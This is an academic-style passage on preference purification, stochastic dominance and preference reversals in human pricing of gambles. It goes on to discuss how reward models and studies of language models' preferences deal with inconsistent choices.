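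Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that preference purification assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would appear if we removed a layer of psychological interference. They see no evidence for such an agent. In one of their examples, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, whereas students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems unreasonable for the question to make so much difference, but that doesn't show which figure is too high or too low. In another example, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Psychology can explain why hunger affects the choice, but it can't show whether a worker truly prefers an apple or a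 chocolate bar.

Infante and colleagues also find a tension in the work of Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who want to help people make choices that are better by their own standards. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein say that these customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". If so, it is unclear what standard of their own the customers could be failing to meet.

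Yet Infante and colleagues allow that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, we can reasonably assume that a customer who pays more than necessary has made an error, because the offers can be ranked objectively by cost. G24 and G0 are much closer to this case than to the mug, because G24 gives the same chance of $96 as G0, plus something extra.

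Others defend purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases it on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, likewise thinks that purified preferences are best understood as the ones people ought to have, given what they want, whether or not they already have them.

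Thoma nevertheless thinks that purification often fails. One of her examples is a person who compares three flats.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

The person prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. They prefer E to D because E is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Transitivity requires them to give up at least one of these preferences but does not determine which. Their desires may not settle this either, because they may never have decided how much space or closeness to nature they would give up for a shorter commute. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer, from the claim that people ought to have precise preferences, that there is a precise fact about what is best for them now.

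The same is true of the prices of $80 for G0 and $74 for G24. A well-meaning adviser could remove the violation by raising the price of G24 to $81 or lowering the price of G0 to $73. But given an offer of $76 for G24, the person should refuse after the first change and accept after the second. The adviser can't determine from dominance alone whether selling would be good for the person. Dominance does imply that the person would be better off with G24 than with G0, whichever prices they settle on.

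Thoma sees two honest ways for economists to proceed. They can leave some comparisons of welfare undecided, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do in their method. Or they can use a more objective standard of what is good for people and admit that they are no longer just deferring to those people's own judgments.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

Other critics doubt that coherence matters much. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued that we should judge decisions by how well they work in the world, not by whether they fit an abstract rule. For example, someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, has coherent beliefs, but acting on them could be fatal.

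Three psychologists searched for evidence that incoherence is costly and found very little. None of 107 articles on intransitivity and money pumps showed anyone repeatedly losing money through intransitive choices among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only four tested whether the inconsistency was costly, and in all four, people quickly learned to reduce the reversals or their cost. The psychologists also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of costly incoherence. They received ten studies and thought only one deserved a closer look.

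Arkes and colleagues rightly add that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Hardly anyone had looked for such evidence. The results also do not undermine the money-pump arguments, which are about what people's preferences would lead them to accept, whether or not they ever meet a trader who exploits them. If people change their answers as soon as they start losing money, that suggests they see something wrong with their original answers.

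Some of the critics' evidence even suggests that incoherence can be useful. In one example, from a 2007 paper by the biologist Alasdair Houston and colleagues, an animal must survive the winter. It uses one unit of energy each period and gains two whenever it finds food.

| Feeding place | Chance of finding food | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
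| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal has moderate reserves, its best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices make sense if the animal will keep facing the same two places. With only A and B available, it should build up its reserves at B, since at A it only breaks even on average and could starve after a run of bad luck. With A and C available, it can stay safe at A and go to C if its reserves run low. Choosing A therefore means something different in each case, and the apparent cycle disappears once we describe the options fully. In Crupi and Girotto's terms, the animal's behaviour does not conflict with the standard. The animal also never chooses B over C, which is as dangerous as B but has more food.

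Arkes and colleagues also argue that complete coherence is impossible for a human mind. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 people has 3,000 beliefs, which form 4,498,500 pairs. They estimate that checking one pair a second would take over six years of eight-hour days, but it would take about 156 such days. Their point still holds, because nobody has 156 days to spend on this and checking pairs would not detect every inconsistency. But someone could respect dominance across all gambles without comparing any two, by pricing each at its expected value.

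The critics' table of coherence rules does not include dominance, which is the rule least vulnerable to their argument. They want to judge choices by results, and a stochastically dominated gamble always pays less on average. A quick pricing method that sometimes violates dominance could still be worth using if it saved enough time. That would justify tolerating occasional mistakes about G0 and G24, but G0 would still be the worse gamble.

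### Why the case against independence is stronger

People who reject independence can say what they care about. Those who make Allais's choices value the certainty of gamble 1, and those who make Ellsberg's value knowing their chances. Their reasons apply to many other choices, economists have turned them into general theories, and some people keep the preferences after hearing the argument against them. Herweg and colleagues also classed a much larger share of violations as intentional for branch independence than for dominance. These findings are some evidence against the claim that every reasonable person accepts independence on reflection. They do not prove that independence is not a requirement, since many people seem to have no firm view about it.

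Transitivity is in a stronger position. Guala describes a 1969 experiment by Tversky in which subjects made cyclic choices while believing that transitivity was a basic part of rational choice. By Savage's test, their behaviour does not count against transitivity, because they would not have defended those choices.

There is hardly any informed dissent from dominance between sums of money. The objections from regret and from prizes that a person cannot rank do not apply when people price G24 and G0 one at a time. Configural-weight theory predicts that people will price G0 higher, but does not imply that they should. Perhaps dissent would be easier to find if Allais and later theorists had been as willing to question dominance as independence. To argue against dominance, someone would have to understand both gambles, want only the money, and explain why a 5% chance of $24 makes a gamble worse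 than a 5% chance of nothing does.

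## Learning from human judgments, and testing language models

Anyone who builds a machine to learn what people want must decide, as economists must, which of people's conflicting judgments to count. This problem comes up in training language models, the programs behind chatbots. People compare pairs of answers that a model has written, and a second program learns to score answers to fit these comparisons. Developers then train the model to write answers that score highly.

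### One score for each option

This kind of training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each option has a single score *s*, and the chance that someone picks A over B depends only on the two scores:

*P*(A over B) = e^*s*(A) / [e^*s*(A) + e^*s*(B)]

Options with equal scores win equally often, and an option that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time. Using the formula amounts to assuming that each option has one fixed utility and that people make random errors when they compare options, so every inconsistency counts as noise.

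Suppose one system learns from direct choices between G24 and G0, and another learns from the prices that Birnbaum's students set as neutral judges in 1992. The second system counts the gamble with the higher price as the winner.

| What the system learns from | Share of people who favoured G24 | Estimated lead of G24 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 93% | 2.6 |
| Prices, leaving out ties | 29% | −0.9 |

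The two systems learn opposite rankings, and more data of the same kind would only make the second system's wrong estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for G24's lead would run from −1.3 to −0.4 after 100 pairs of prices, and from −0.92 to −0.83 after 10,000. Combining the two kinds of data wouldn't reliably correct the ranking, because G24 would come first only if direct choices made up more than about a third of the data, a proportion unrelated to the gambles themselves.

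Some models also allow for lapses, in which the chooser picks an option at random. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) includes a lapse probability. Lapses bring the share of correct answers closer to half but, like symmetric noise, never push it below half. So a system that allowed for lapses would still infer from the prices that people want G0.

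Learning from the amounts, and not just from which is higher, has the same drawback. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, divide each answer into three parts: what the best-fitting utility implies, a persistent discrepancy, and noise. Repeating a question averages out the noise but leaves the discrepancy. Suppose people price G24 at $74 and G0 at $80 on average, but judge G24 to be worth $1.20 more in a direct comparison. The least-squares fit to all three answers is $76.40 for G24 and $77.60 for G0. Each answer is then off by $2.40, and G0 still has the higher value.

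A designer could rule out this ranking in advance. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), a comparison of methods for predicting certainty equivalents, uses simulated pricing rules in which a gamble's price never falls when one of its prizes rises. But a system held to that condition and given only the average prices of $74 and $80 would fit them best by valuing both gambles at $77, which avoids the wrong ranking but doesn't produce the right one. The condition also comes from the designer's view of what people want, since the prices imply the opposite ranking.

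### Behaviour does not separate preferences from errors

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with two components. A reward function gives the value to the person of each possible action, and a planner turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes:

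behaviour = planner(reward function)

A system that observes only the behaviour has to work out both components. Someone who chooses G24 but prices G0 higher could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| More money | They choose well but make mistakes in pricing |
| G0 more than G24 | They price accurately but make mistakes in choosing |
| To choose G24 and to price G0 higher | They do exactly what they want |
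| Nothing in particular | They would behave this way whatever they wanted |
| Less money | They act as if they wanted more, with the same mistakes in pricing |

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since every row of the table predicts the same actions.

Preferring simpler explanations gives almost no reason to think that the person wants more money and not less. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation needs enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The third and fourth rows need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest, while the first row also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Turning the first row into the fifth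 takes little more than two minus signs, so those two explanations are almost equally simple.

This part of the argument is less rigorous because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open question.

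Machines can still learn what people want if designers add assumptions about which behaviour to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. For G24 and G0, it would be enough to assume that people want more money, or that their answers are more reliable when dominance is transparent. Asking people to reconsider their prices would also help, but only if the system assumed that the revised prices were a better guide to what people want than the original ones.

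These assumptions work less well when neither option dominates. If someone prices a long shot above a likely win but chooses the likely win, wanting more money is compatible with both the prices and the choice. A designer who trusts the choice is partly deciding for that person what they want.

### Do language models have a single ranking?

Researchers now use the same methods to study the choices that language models make. Much of this work goes back to Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who asked 23 models in *Utility Engineering* which of two states of the world they would prefer. There were 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about pairs in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with a standard deviation σ(*x*):

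*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²])

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. The formula fitted larger models better, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent values as they grow.

A few months earlier, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) had reported that even the most advanced models of the time could not rank options consistently. One model changed the relative order of a circle, a square and a triangle when a star was added to the list.

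Chawla and colleagues then tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs from four sets of 50 items, picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

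Every model violated this condition on every set of items by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Most of this evidence does not refute the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used. The condition holds if the noise has the same distribution for every item, but their formula lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C average 1 and 0 with standard deviations of only 0.1. B then beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 58% of the time. A full cycle like GPT-OSS's is stronger evidence against the formula, because under either kind of noise the option with the higher average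 utility wins more than half the time, which rules out a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several consistent rankings. Suppose that a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | A | B | C |
| Ranking 2 | B | C | A |
| Ranking 3 | C | A | B |

A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of this kind often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did, and the effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and item set, the best fit had only one ranking, so the inconsistencies there need some other explanation. The mixture also need not reflect different values, since fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about half-lives took about four rankings, even though those questions have correct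 answers.

If every ranking in a mixture puts G24 above G0, the mixture does too. A mixture of rankings could therefore explain cycles in a model's choices, but it could explain violations of dominance only if some of the rankings violated dominance themselves.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model received 12 sets of these choices.

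| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts which act wins at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts which act wins at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings explains the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

A mixture fits fewer sets than a single ranking because the first condition allows any probabilities on the correct side of one half. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts every winner. But a ranking can satisfy at most two of A above B, B above C and C above A, so in any mixture the probabilities of these three add up to at most 2. Here they add up to .90 + .90 + .45 = 2.25. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted must obey the same limit, so they can be wrong even if they predict better than a single ranking.

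Wasson and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or which comparisons broke it, in 26 of 30 cases. When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models met both the first condition and the mixture condition. Gemini's average answers fitted a mixture even though none of its individual sets did. Such averaging may partly explain the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, since they combined answers to both orders before looking for cycles.

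### Dominance in models' choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested dominance more directly. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios by giving a one-letter answer without reasoning first. The prompt described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In each row of the table, 1 is a perfect score.

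| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Makes transitive choices | .857 | 1.000 |
| Is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | .000 | .836 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | .122 | .920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and the other 11 models scored between .957 and 1.000. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance". But a portfolio can have a higher mean return and lower risk than another without stochastically dominating it. If returns are normally distributed, the riskier portfolio has a better chance of an extremely high return, so neither portfolio stochastically dominates the other. G24, however, stochastically dominates G0 and also has a higher mean and a lower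 standard deviation (about $15.70, against $20.90 for G0).

The models' bias towards one position makes the perfect score less impressive. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models picked the same letter at least 95% of the time on average. All but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option. Buchanan and Foster observe that this does no harm when the portfolios are the same, and they removed the bias from the other tests by averaging over both orders. But suppose that being listed first adds 3 to an option's lead in the Bradley–Terry formula, and being the better portfolio adds 1. The model then picks the better portfolio 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The better portfolio's average lead is still 1, so the model gets a perfect score for dominance even though it often chooses the worse portfolio.

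This was also an easy test. The prompt gave the models the mean and the risk of each portfolio, so identifying the better one required no calculation. People rarely make mistakes in choices like that either. A harder test would use Birnbaum's three-branch gambles, in which the description hides the dominance.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering tend to be more consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report this in *Sparks of Rationality*, where they tested several families of models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Reasoning also made models more likely to choose the option with the higher expected value, and a model that always did so would never violate stochastic dominance in direct choices. But reasoning did not make them follow expected utility theory everywhere. Qwen3-4B, for example, strongly favoured a bet with known odds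 over one with unknown odds.

Recent models can also differ greatly from older ones. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure sum 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and 3% of the time when it had the lower. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. Results from small or older models that answer with a single letter are therefore a poor guide to the best current systems.

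### Rankings that do not work as incentives

A consistent ranking might still have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted the same models' other choices with an average accuracy of .944.

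The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcomes the sponsor would fund.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
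| Direct instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no different from chance. Telling the models to try harder improved their work, so the result can't be because they were already writing as well as they could. They also responded to some consequences, writing worse entries when the outcomes were harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked these outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the effect need not come from a ranking of outcomes.

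These models have preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose, at least when someone makes them pick between two options, but the evidence is much weaker if preferences are judgments that explain behaviour more widely. The experiment shows that the models' rankings are a poor basis for predicting what they will put effort into. It doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless, because a person can also prefer one charity to another and work equally hard for both.

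### When models name prices

Comparing prices with direct choices would bring these tests closer to the human experiments. Ford and colleagues did something similar with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model read a description of a user's preferences, then estimated the most the user would pay for each of several flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate prompts, the models compared two offers and stated how much the price of one would have to change to make the offers equally good.

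Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and up to $450 for flight B, which costs $420. These estimates make A the better offer by $20. If the model, when asked to compare the flights directly, says that B could cost $15 more than it does and still match A, that answer favours B and contradicts the estimates.

No single set of utilities could reproduce any model's answers. Depending on the model, the direct answer differed by more than chance from the one its prices implied in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 13%, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. These are preference reversals without any risk, though neither offer dominated the other. The models were also predicting what someone else would pay. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so people might be just as inconsistent.

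Other studies estimate what a model would pay from its choices alone. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that rewording questions about hotel rooms changed these estimates considerably. In *PriceBench* (2026), changing the answer format made booking agents more or less decisive but almost never reversed their preference for lower prices and better reviews. The direction of a model's choices may therefore be fairly stable across formats, but neither result shows whether the prices it states would agree with its choices.

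In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) compared a language model's certainty equivalents for gambles with its choices between them. The small model Gemma-2-9B stated a certainty equivalent for each gamble and made 3,000 choices between pairs. The gambles paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. The gambles the model favoured differed noticeably between the two tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not look for violations of dominance, but their design would allow it, because moving some probability from $0 to $50 always produces a gamble that dominates the original.

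The closest match to the human pricing experiments is part of a survey on a different topic. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) gave seven models questions that people in 53 countries had already answered. In two of the questions, the model had to state the most it would pay for ($100, .9; $10) and for ($100, .9; $0). Each model answered the questions 100 times, and the researchers recorded its median prices.

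| | ($100, .9; $10) | ($100, .9; $0) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $91 | $90 |
| Median price, six models | $91 | $90 |
| Median price, one model | $10 | $90 |
| Average of the countries' median prices | about $28.60 | about $29.70 |

Erdem and Ashok report averages for people and models together, and the last row removes the models. People priced the worse gamble slightly higher on average, as in the human experiments, although averages of medians don't show how many individuals did so. Six of the models gave the exact expected value of both gambles, even though they were told that no calculation was needed. The seventh violated dominance, but a price equal to the lowest prize looks more like a misreading of the question than like the human mistake.

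No published experiment seems to have been designed to test whether language models price G0 above G24. A good one would collect each price in a separate session, so that the model could not compare the gambles, and would change the dollar amounts in case the model had learned the published examples. It would also have the model choose directly between the same gambles, presented in both orders, with and without reasoning first.

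The experiment would need many repetitions, because the two gambles differ by only $1.20 in expected value. If a model's prices had a standard deviation of $5, the difference between the average prices would have a standard error of $1.83 with 15 prices for each gamble and $0.35 with 400.

A model that calculates expected values would easily pass the test. To learn whether a model respects dominance when it has no formula to apply, the experimenters could use John List's auction and ask it to price the set of baseball cards with the three lesser cards and, separately, the set without them.
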